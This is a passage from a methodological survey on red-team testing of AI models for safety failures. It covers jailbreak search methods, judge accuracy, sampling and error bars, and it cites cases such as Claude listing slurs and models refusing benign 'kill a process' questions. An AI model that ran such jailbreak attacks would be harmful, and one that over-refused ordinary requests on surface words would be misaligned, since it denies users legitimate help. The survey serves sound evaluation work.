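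The fairness case shows how contestable the mapping from a claim to test prompts can be. In its system card, Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes declines to answer questions on a bias test even when it has enough information. Anthropic writes that this makes the model less informative but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues treat the quoted words as a general claim about the model. They mapped it to prompts such as a request for slurs to use against Black people, which Claude refused. When asked in a variant which slurs will be used against Asian Americans, Claude listed some and presented the list as useful for education or content moderation, and it did so again in four further runs.

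In context, though, the sentence seems to describe what happens when the model declines to answer on one test. A list of slurs offered for content moderation is not obviously a stereotyped output either. The intent may also have changed, because the original prompt asks for words to use against people, while the variant asks what words others will use. A reader who rejects this mapping would count 5 contradicted claims out of 8.

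The study is also limited to two models, three domains and 97 prompts from one benchmark. The researchers agreed only moderately on whether refusal was the right criterion (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.457) and on the flagged cases (0.557). Only 66% of the 150 sampled variants met their standard for being understandable. The count of claims that no prompt tested is probably the most useful result, because a developer can act on it by writing the missing prompts.

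*SpecEval* (2025) automates the writing of test prompts from individual statements in a developer's behaviour specification. A language model identifies themes that a statement implies, such as giving encouragement or avoiding false hope, and expands each theme into concrete prompts. A judge model then scores the responses. This gives every statement some prompts, but in the published examples GPT-4.1 both produced and judged the responses. If the same model does both and misreads a statement, it can break the rule and then approve its own response.

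Sometimes the specification is unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), the judge checks responses against OpenAI's published Model Spec and can answer "ambiguous" as well as "compliant" or "non-compliant". Other tests would benefit from an "ambiguous" verdict too. If the phishing specification leaves unclear whether the assistant may write fake emails for a company's own security training, the tester should report the gap to whoever maintains the specification rather than score the response as a failure.

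### Comparing related prompts

Metamorphic testing checks whether a model treats related inputs consistently, so a tester can sometimes find faults without first writing a correct answer. For example, the tester asks the assistant, "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" and then, "How do I close a frozen program on my laptop?" Both questions mean the same thing, so the assistant should help with both. If it refuses the first because of the word "kill", the tester has found a fault.

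The rule that two inputs with the same meaning should get the same treatment is called a metamorphic relation. Under other metamorphic relations, the treatment should change. For example, if a question about getting past a forgotten password is changed from "my email account" to "my neighbour's email account", an assistant that helped with the first version should be more cautious with the second.

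*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) catalogues 191 such relations from earlier research. The study implemented 36 of them and ran 561,297 groups of related inputs on three models, across four language tasks. False alarms remained a major challenge, because edits meant to preserve a sentence's meaning often changed it. LEST had the same problem, as it is also a form of metamorphic testing and assumes that a model which refuses a request should also refuse a rewording of it.

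Random variation also causes false alarms. If a model fails on a prompt with probability p, two independent responses to the same prompt will get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p = 10%. The tester should therefore collect several responses to each version of the prompt and compare the failure rates. In LEST, each refusal of an original prompt seems to rest on one response, so a few of the 19 confirmed failures may reflect chance more than wording.

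Metamorphic testing can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. An assistant that wrote a phishing email for every version of a request would satisfy the relation.

### Covering combinations of features

Phishing requests vary in several ways at once, such as the organization to imitate, the tone, the language and the excuse the user gives. Four such features with five options each make 625 combinations, too many for a test of 200 prompts. Combinatorial testing uses a smaller set of prompts, called a covering array, that still includes every combination of options from any two features, or any three. Covering every pair takes 25 well-chosen prompts, so that each tone appears with each language, each excuse with each organization, and so on. Covering every combination of three takes 125 prompts.

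The method assumes, as *TestifAI* (2026) states, that most failures involve only a few features at a time. There is good evidence for this in ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites an analysis of fault reports in which testing all pairs could have detected over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%. Language models are different enough that these percentages may not carry over.

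A claim that all pairs are covered also means little unless the tester says how they divided up the features, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If the phishing tester merges tone and language into one feature with 25 options, covering all pairs takes at least 125 prompts. Keeping them separate takes only 25 prompts but gives a weaker guarantee.

Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, applied the idea to safety prompts. They crossed 14 safety categories with 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques, which gives 420 combinations, and had a language model write prompts for them. They did this partly because existing datasets are unbalanced. In one, only 1 of 839 drug-related entries mentioned fentanyl. Their prompts uncovered nearly twice as many unsafe responses as the same number of prompts from a static dataset. The coverage may not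 explain this difference, however, because the model writing the prompts also had access to current news and to examples that had already produced unsafe responses from GPT-3.5.

A more direct comparison was less favourable to ASTRAL. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) gave four methods two hours each to find unsafe responses from six models. On only two models, ASTRAL beat both random selection and a combinatorial method that covered sets of four features. Otherwise the three methods performed about equally, which the researchers take to indicate "limited benefit from coverage-based guidance".

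The paper's own method, STELLAR, keeps the feature combinations that came closest to producing a failure, recombines them and tries again. On average, its prompts produced failures at 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative. Some of that lead may be spurious, because GPT-4o mini both guided the search and gave the final verdicts, so the search could have favored prompts for which GPT-4o mini's verdicts were wrong. Random selection also found a wider variety of failures than STELLAR on four of the six models.

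A search like this is useful for finding failures, but its failure rate does not estimate how often the model fails on any natural set of requests. STELLAR's 27% failure rate for GPT-5-Chat is high partly because the search favored the kinds of prompts that had already caused failures.

### Coverage inside the model

Programmers often measure how many lines of their code a set of tests has run, because a line that no test has run could contain any mistake. Researchers have looked for an equivalent measure for neural networks, at first by counting how many of a network's neurons a set of inputs activates.

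According to Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, neuron counts suit language models badly, because most neurons have nothing to do with safety. RACC instead measures coverage along a small number of directions in the model's internal activity. As a model processes a prompt x, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h(x). Wei and colleagues recorded these lists for 100 harmful prompts, the calibration set, and used a standard technique (principal component analysis) to find the 64 directions along which they varied most. The strength of direction j for a new prompt is

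fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where vⱼ is the direction and μ is the average list for the calibration set. The simplest of RACC's six criteria is the share of the 64 directions whose strength exceeds a threshold for at least one test prompt. On one model, Vicuna 7B, a plain set of harmful prompts reached 53%.

Two other criteria also measure directions one at a time. One counts the directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt, and the other counts the levels of strength that the prompts reach. The remaining three measure combinations of directions. They count the pairs of directions that are active together, how many of 32 clusters of calibration prompts the test reaches, and how many of those clusters have a test prompt far from their centre.

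Wei and colleagues argue that adding rewordings or harmless prompts to a test should hardly raise its coverage, while adding prompts that get a harmful response should raise it most. They checked this on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table gives the average change in coverage on SORRY-Bench after each addition.

| Prompts added | RACC | Neuron-based criteria |
|---|---|---|
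| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% |

The neuron-based criteria reward harmless padding most of all, so they are clearly unsuitable here. RACC handles padding and repetition much better.

The evidence that higher RACC coverage finds more failures is weaker. Wei and colleagues took a pool of attack prompts, 70% of which had failed, and ranked them in batches by how much each batch raised coverage. The first half of the ranking contained an average of 110 to 115 successful attacks with RACC and 89 with neuron coverage. They report no random ranking for comparison, but a random order should score about 0.5 on their summary measure, where neuron coverage scored 0.56 and RACC scored 0.66 to 0.70. RACC therefore had a real but moderate advantage in sorting attacks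 whose outcomes were already known.

Some detailed results go against the method. When Wei and colleagues varied the settings of the three single-direction criteria on Vicuna and SORRY-Bench, successful jailbreaks never raised coverage more than ordinary harmful requests did, although they describe the opposite pattern. In a case study, the prompt that added most to the pair criterion was a harmless question about protecting user data from hackers.

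RACC also measures coverage only against its calibration set, so it can't reveal kinds of harm missing from that set. It needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have, and Wei and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. For now, such coverage criteria are probably best for removing near-duplicates and spotting neglected topics. A high score is not evidence that the model is safe, or even that the test would have found its failures.

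### Random, stratified and convenience samples

A tester can use a specification and a list of features to decide what kinds of prompts to include, but not how many of each. The number of each kind depends on whether the result should apply only to those prompts or to a larger set of requests.

In a random sample, every request in the larger set has a known chance of selection, which justifies generalizing from the sample to the set. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used some random sampling and 7.0% used only random sampling. More than half relied at least partly on targeted sampling, in which the makers define a space of tasks and deliberately choose items from it. Convenience sampling takes whatever is at hand, which can introduce unintended biases. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers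 that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

Random sampling requires a list to draw from, and no list of all possible phishing requests exists. The company could draw from its logs of real conversations, if privacy rules allow. Those logs would represent its current users reasonably well, but would miss future requests from people who have not yet thought of using the assistant for fraud.

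Stratified sampling divides the requests into groups and samples within each. This guarantees enough prompts in rare groups, but the tester then has to weight the results. Suppose the 200 phishing prompts consist of 100 that imitate banks, 50 that imitate employers and 50 that imitate government offices, with true failure rates of 1%, 2% and 4%. The plain average is the familiar 2%. If 80% of real phishing requests imitate banks, 15% employers and 5% government offices, the rate for real requests is

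0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.05 × 4% = 1.3%.

Both figures are correct, for different distributions of requests. The tester should publish each group's rate so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Whether the prompts ask for anything forbidden

Even a careful sample of prompts is useless if the prompts do not test the clause in the specification. A test has content validity to the degree that its items represent all the important aspects of what it is supposed to measure. A phishing test lacks content validity if it includes only emails in English, or if a model could answer its prompts without breaking any rule.

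Chouldechova and colleagues found the second problem in the 160 "harmful" prompts, 10 for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, that Chu and colleagues had written to compare jailbreaks. Even without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the prompts counted as successful attacks, depending on the model, and in some categories the figure reached 80% to 94%. Many of the prompts were harmless, so these rates don't necessarily show that the models were very unsafe. One prompt in the adult content category, for example, asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

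Chouldechova and colleagues then compared the ten prompts on political activities with the version of OpenAI's usage policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have violated the policy for only one prompt and clearly would not have for two. The other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as help build an AI system for lobbying, rather than asking it to do so. In one borderline case, Llama 3 answered a request for persuasive campaign phone scripts with a template so generic that it was hardly persuasive. It refused the one clearly violating prompt, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

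A model that refused that prompt and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90% without any clear violation. Chu and colleagues had concluded that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading because the prompts do not measure violations of the ban. Their own verdicts also depend on how broadly one reads the word "facilitating" in the policy's ban on facilitating campaigning. But they published their reasons for each prompt, so readers who disagree can reclassify prompts and recount the violations.

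The phishing team can run the same check before it sends any prompts to the assistant. For each prompt, two people who know the specification imagine the most helpful response and independently decide whether it would break the clause. "Can you write phishing emails?" fails the check because a truthful "yes" gives a fraudster nothing to send. The team can rewrite such prompts as actual requests and report any that remain borderline separately from the rest.

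## Deciding which responses count as failures

The phishing team needs to decide whether each of the 2,000 responses counts as a failure, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) scored one jailbreak method using three language models as judges, all with the same instructions. The attack success rate ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge. All three judges were small open models, so stronger ones might differ less.

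### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | Cost | Consistency | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Almost nothing | Same verdict every time | Flags safe answers that lack a stock refusal; misses help that comes with an apology |
| Trained classifier | Low | High for a fixed version | Does worse on text unlike its training examples; hard to adapt to a new policy |
| Language model with a rubric | Moderate | Can vary between runs and with the rubric's wording | Mistakes a cooperative tone or a shared topic for real help |
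| Human panel | High | Varies between people, and over a long day | Fatigue; different readings of the policy |

A keyword rule counts a response as a failure unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 such phrases to score about 215,000 responses at no cost. But many safe answers contain no refusal phrase. In an example from Davis and colleagues, someone asks for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and the model replies with a warning to keep children away from it. A rule that checks only for an opening refusal phrase counts this reply as a successful jailbreak.

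*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword rule with GPT-4 as judges of 100 responses that three experts had labelled. The published percentages imply that 38 were real failures and that each judge missed 5 of them. Of the 62 acceptable responses, the keyword rule wrongly flagged 33 and GPT-4 only 3.

Language models used as judges make subtler mistakes. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, they often rely on surface cues such as "sure" or "here is a tutorial", and misjudge harmful content inside a fictional story. In another example from Davis and colleagues, someone asks how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices. The model instead explains how to investigate a hacked wallet, but the judge still counts the attack as a success.

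Davis and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by inferring the request from the response. A language model sees only the response and writes the request that the response's content would answer. In a separate call, the model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The model then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks whichever matches the original, or neither. The response counts as a failure if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. For the jailbreak that judges had scored from 6% to 88%, this method cut the gap between them from 82 points to 12. It misses some real failures, though, because a partly helpful response may not contain enough to reconstruct the request.

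*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges on the same human-labelled responses, using the same general language model for the five judges that need one. On a set of 400 responses, JADES was the most accurate (92.3%). It splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, reached 89.5%. HarmBench, a trained classifier, reached 88.3%. Judges that rely mainly on a single overall verdict did worse, so some structure in the rubric seems to help.

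The team that built JADES also made that set of 400, which could have favoured their judge. But JADES also came first on a rival team's set of 330 responses, with 95.2% accuracy. Only 73 of those 330 were real failures, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate. JailbreakBench, one of the single-verdict judges, was 85.5% accurate on this set, yet about 35% of its flags were wrong.

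Human verdicts are the usual standard, but they are expensive. RAND, a US research organization, found that its best rubric-based judge did at least as well as a small pilot group of nonexperts, while taking several orders of magnitude less time and money. That result is little evidence of how the judge would compare with experts. For most teams, it is probably most practical to have an automated judge grade every response and people grade a well-chosen sample.

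### What the judge's errors do to the score

As before, α is the true failure rate. The judge flags a share of the real failures, its true positive rate (TPR), and these make up TPR × α of all responses. It also wrongly flags a share of the acceptable ones, its false positive rate (FPR), which adds FPR × (1 − α). The expected measured rate, m, is the sum:

m = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose the phishing judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. On average, it flags 36 of the 40 real failures and 98 of the 1,960 acceptable responses. The measured failure rate is therefore 134 out of 2,000, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%, and almost three-quarters of the flags are wrong. This judge would overstate any true rate below one third and understate any rate above it.

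The same errors can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true failure rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, against 0.76 and 0.16 on the second:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

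0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

Equal accuracy therefore isn't enough for a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a real case in which both a keyword rule and a GPT-4 judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, an error they rarely made with other models. Some attack methods can have the same effect because they add strings of gibberish to the prompt, which may produce confused responses that judges wrongly flag.

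### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the equation for α gives

α = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the phishing test, the corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which matches the true rate. The correction doesn't show which 36 of the 134 flags are right. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges.

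The formula works badly if TPR and FPR are close together, because it then divides by a number near zero. If they are equal, the judge flags failures and acceptable responses at the same rate, so the measured rate contains no information about α.

When failures are rare, small errors in a judge's assumed FPR can greatly change the estimated failure rate, even if the judge is decent. If the phishing judge's FPR is really 4%, the same 134 flags give a corrected rate of 3.1%. At 6% the corrected rate is 0.8%, and at 7% it is negative. The TPR matters much less, since lowering it from 0.90 to 0.70 only raises the estimate from 2% to 2.6%.

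The team has to estimate both error rates from human labels, so their uncertainty belongs in the result too. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate. With n test responses, and human labels on n₀ acceptable responses and n₁ failures, it is

[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

The first term comes from the limited size of the test, and the other two from uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the team estimates the judge's error rates from 200 acceptable responses and 200 failures saved from earlier tests. The standard error is then about 1.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the 2% rate itself. About 88% of the variance comes from the FPR term, so more labels on acceptable responses would help most. (The first term also treats all 2,000 responses as independent, which is optimistic.)

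If people instead read 400 randomly chosen responses from the test and ignored the judge, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels on the test itself. Even with unlimited test responses, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both failures and acceptable responses gives a more precise estimate only if the true failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 2%, the judge would have to be right more than 98% of the time.

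When failures are rare, it is better to have people read every response the judge flags. Here they would read 134 responses and find the 36 real failures, so false alarms would no longer affect the result. The team would then estimate how many failures the judge missed by checking a random sample of the other 1,866 responses. The LEST researchers did the first of these steps, reading all 312 flagged cases and confirming 19.

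Correcting one model's scores with a judge's error rates measured on another model's answers can mislead. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. On the biology questions, one judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by about 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, the worse model came out ahead in one comparison, with high confidence.

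An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the remaining responses. Fiedler found that it works better than Rogan and Gladen's correction when the judge is weak. Lee and colleagues point out that it becomes biased if failures are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the test. That difference does not bias the correction, but the correction does need the judge to make errors at the same rates in the sample and the test. A team can avoid both problems by labelling a random sample of each tested model's responses.

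### How reliable safety judges are

Safety judges' published error rates often come from easier material than the responses in a red teaming study. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four judges on the outputs of four open models under five kinds of attack, with human labels for 6,642 responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Their performance also depended on the combination of model and attack. The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% accurate on those of a larger Gemma model.

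However, "coin flip" is too harsh a description of these judges in general. Before any labelling, the researchers ran another judge, a version of StrongReject, and kept only the responses it flagged. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would get right. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, about 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts are clear.) The result shows that many of the first judge's flags were false, but not how many failures it missed.

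False flags accumulate when an attacker can retry. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

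Two other studies changed the judge's instructions but not the material it judged. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, by restructuring sentences, substituting equivalent words or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewording preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, strictness and three other aspects. Four small commercial models then judged up to 500 records of AI agents at work.

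Even without rewording and with the temperature at zero, repeated runs gave different verdicts in 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs, depending on the judge. Rewording changed a further 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts, although the lowest figure was not statistically significant. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect, changing up to 9.1% of one judge's verdicts beyond the normal variation.

Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, all but one of them from unsafe to safe. This effect was several times larger than that of meaningless changes, which undercuts their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes after rewording. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent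 policies, but some or all of these could be ordinary variation between runs.

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), the other study, found that judges' verdicts were much harder to change. It gave 13 judges definitions of safety that differed from the usual one. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On 779 items in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed over 15%. Giving them the ordinary definition barely affected their accuracy, so that definition seems to have had little influence on their verdicts.

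The judges could usually follow an unfamiliar rule if it didn't conflict with their training. Most correctly applied an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to answer "class 1" or "class 2", they followed the two altered definitions more than twice as well, but still imperfectly.

These results are compatible, because a judge may easily become more lenient within familiar categories and still fail to apply a policy that changes their boundaries. The number of changed verdicts that Weng and colleagues counted also doesn't show that the right ones changed. If the phishing company allows fake emails for staff training, its judge may keep flagging them regardless of the rubric. The team should include such cases when it checks the judge. It could also try asking the judge whether a response contains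 specific things, such as an imitation of a real bank and a request for a password, instead of whether it is unsafe.

### How to validate a judge

To estimate how many failures the judge misses, the team also needs human labels on unflagged responses. A simple random sample is easy to interpret, but a sample of 200 of the phishing responses would contain only about 4 real failures, too few for a useful estimate of the TPR.

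One solution is to sample flagged and borderline responses more heavily and then weight the results. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) is a good example, though it relied on a single annotator. That person labelled 250 responses, with extra ones from either side of the judge's cut-off, and the researchers weighted each group by its share of the full data. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones would have raised one attack success rate by 7.2 points and lowered another by 3.4, but no main ranking changed.

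Without the weights, such a sample can be very misleading. If the phishing team read all 134 flagged responses and 134 of the others, it would probably find 36 failures in the first group and none in the second. The judge would seem to catch every failure, when it actually misses 4 in 40.

Labellers should work independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which model or attack produced the response. The team should use fresh responses for the final check, because a rubric adjusted until it fits one set of labels will look better on that set than on others.

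Overall agreement is a poor summary when failures are rare. The phishing judge agrees with the truth on 1,898 of 2,000 responses, or 94.9%. A judge that never flags anything would manage 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the chance agreement is 91.6%, because most of the judge's labels and most of the true labels are "acceptable". Kappa is therefore about 0.40 for the phishing judge and 0 for the judge that never flags anything.

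A judge with a high kappa can still be biased. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the main judge agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, with a kappa of 0.90. But all five errors were false positives, so the judge overstated how often the attacks succeeded. The true positive rate and false positive rate show this kind of bias, and a reader needs both to correct the score.

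Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target system and jailbreak method. Four models and five attacks make 20 groups, so labeling 50 responses in each means reading 1,000. A team that can't label that many should at least check the groups behind its main comparison. It should also check for known biases. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* mentions a preference for longer outputs and for text from the judge's own model family, and proposes a statistical model that estimates such biases and reduces their effect on the result.

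### When people disagree

All of this assumes that people can agree on whether a response is a failure, which they often do, but not always. When JailbreakBench's makers chose a judge, three experts agreed on about 95% of 200 responses, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, raters agreed on 89% of responses.

Readers sometimes disagree about a response because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking the last paragraph when tired. Majority votes and clearer instructions reduce this kind of error. But careful readers may also disagree because the policy supports both verdicts, as it might for simulated phishing emails written for security training. Adding a third reader and taking a majority vote would then hide the ambiguity in the policy without resolving it.

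Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish disagreements caused by real differences in interpretation from those caused by careless errors or by the form itself. If a form offers only "yes" and "no", two readers who both find either answer reasonable may tick different boxes and appear to disagree, although they have the same view. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting readers mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with a clear meaning.

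The choice of form affects which judge a team selects. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate comments for toxicity. The usual validation methods selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for more than one reasonable rating per comment.

The phishing team can preserve its readers' disagreements by publishing the individual labels along with the majority verdict. If three readers all count 30 of the 2,000 responses as failures and still disagree about another 20 after rereading them, the failure rate is 1.5% on the narrow reading of the policy and 2.5% on the broad one. The team could close that gap by clarifying the specification, but not by collecting more labels.

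## Choosing the sample size and reporting uncertainty

Even with every label correct, the phishing team would probably not count exactly 40 failures if it repeated the test. A new set of 200 prompts might contain more wordings that the assistant handles badly, and the same 200 prompts would get new responses. The count also depends on settings such as the temperature and the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 wordings of one judge's instructions.

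Safety papers rarely analyse this variation. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reviewed 40 papers on language model safety and found that only 10% used statistical methods to examine their attack success rates more closely, even counting simple measures such as F1.

The team already fixed the settings when it defined the quantity, but prompts and responses still vary. To account for that variation, the team needs to calculate a sample size, which depends on what it wants to claim.

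### These 200 prompts, or all prompts like them

A failure rate of 2% can refer to the 200 prompts in the test or to phishing requests in general. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST, the US standards agency, published the paper in February 2026 as AI 800-3.

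Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are usually close, but the margin of error for generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for questions the benchmark could have included but didn't. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark may therefore not be enough evidence that their generalized accuracy differs.

Developers often publish the narrower margin. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system cards allow only for variation between attempts at the same problems, which OpenAI warns "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, likewise bases its intervals only on reruns of its 89 tasks. These intervals separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remained separate when Messing also allowed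 for the choice of tasks and for differences in the software that runs the model. The published intervals may be adequate for claims about those 89 tasks, but they are too narrow for claims about command-line work in general.

### Three standard errors for the same 2%

The standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically lands from the true value. If all 2,000 phishing responses were independent, it would be

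√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000) ≈ 0.31 percentage points.

Responses to the same prompt usually aren't independent, though, since a prompt that fails once is more likely to fail again. Call each verdict 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so that its variance is p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same prompt. The sum of m verdicts on one prompt then has a variance made up of m terms of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) terms of ρp(1 − p). Dividing by m² gives the variance of that prompt's average, and dividing by n gives the variance of the average over n independently drawn prompts:

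p(1 − p)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, which survey statisticians have used since the 1960s. It is the variance under repeated questioning divided by the variance for the same number of independent responses.

If 4 of the 200 prompts always fail and the others never do, any two verdicts on the same prompt agree, so ρ = 1. With m = 10 responses per prompt, the design effect is 10, and the 2,000 responses give the same precision as 200 independent ones. The standard error rises from the 0.31 percentage points calculated under independence to 0.31 × √10 ≈ 0.99.

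That calculation is for a claim about phishing requests in general. If the claim concerns only these 200 prompts, the choice of prompts no longer adds uncertainty, and only luck in the responses remains. With pᵢ again as the failure probability of prompt i, the total variance splits exactly:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variation within prompts, and the variance of the pᵢ is the variation between them. The between-prompt share of the total is ρ. For a claim about the fixed set of prompts, only the within-prompt variation contributes to the uncertainty. This variation is zero if each prompt either always fails or never fails.

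The table uses the three invented assistants from the discussion of any-of-K rates.

| How failures are spread over 200 prompts | ρ | Design effect | Standard error, prompts in general | Standard error, these 200 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails in 2% of responses | 0 | 1 | 0.31 points | 0.31 points |
| 40 prompts fail in 10% of responses, the rest never | 0.08 | 1.7 | 0.41 points | 0.30 points |
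| 4 prompts always fail, the rest never | 1 | 10 | 0.99 points | 0 |

The zero is correct only if each prompt always fails or never fails, which ten responses can't establish. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will produce ten acceptable responses in a row about 60% of the time.

The team can calculate the standard error for prompts in general without estimating ρ. It can average the 10 verdicts on each prompt, take the standard deviation of the 200 averages and divide by √200, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends.

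Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove the randomness in responses. A prompt that fails 60% of the time at normal settings may always fail at temperature zero, so the variation moves from within prompts to between them, where collecting more responses per prompt can't reduce it. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variation that resampling can't remove. The test would also measure the model's behavior at a setting that users may never encounter. Some randomness remains even at temperature zero. Larsen found that 5–12% of prompts still got different verdicts on different tries, partly because of noise in the judging.

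### Prompts that share a source

Prompts can also resemble each other. If the team writes 20 basic requests and rewords each one ten times, the 200 prompts may give little more information than 20 independent ones. The same design effect applies, with m now the number of prompts per basic request.

Miller reports the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 0.44 points when the calculation treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when it allowed for shared passages.

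Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how drawing problems from fewer sources affects the uncertainty of a score on two capability benchmarks. The first consists of school mathematics problems built from templates. Over repeated draws, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from only 10 templates. The 95% intervals that ignored the templates had nearly the same width in both cases, and with 10 templates they contained the true score only about half the time. The second benchmark takes programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The correlation between results from the same repository was only about 0.04, compared with 0.74 for results from the same template. Reworded safety prompts could resemble either benchmark, so a team should measure the correlation in its own data.

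The usual fix is to resample or cluster the data by source, but that needs a reasonable number of sources. When all the programming tasks came from one repository, resampling whole repositories gave intervals that never contained the true score, because every resample was identical. Qiu had more success estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to 93–98% for single attempts, but coverage for success within 16 attempts still fell as low as 76%, so the same correction may not work for any-of-K rates.

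### The mixed model, term by term

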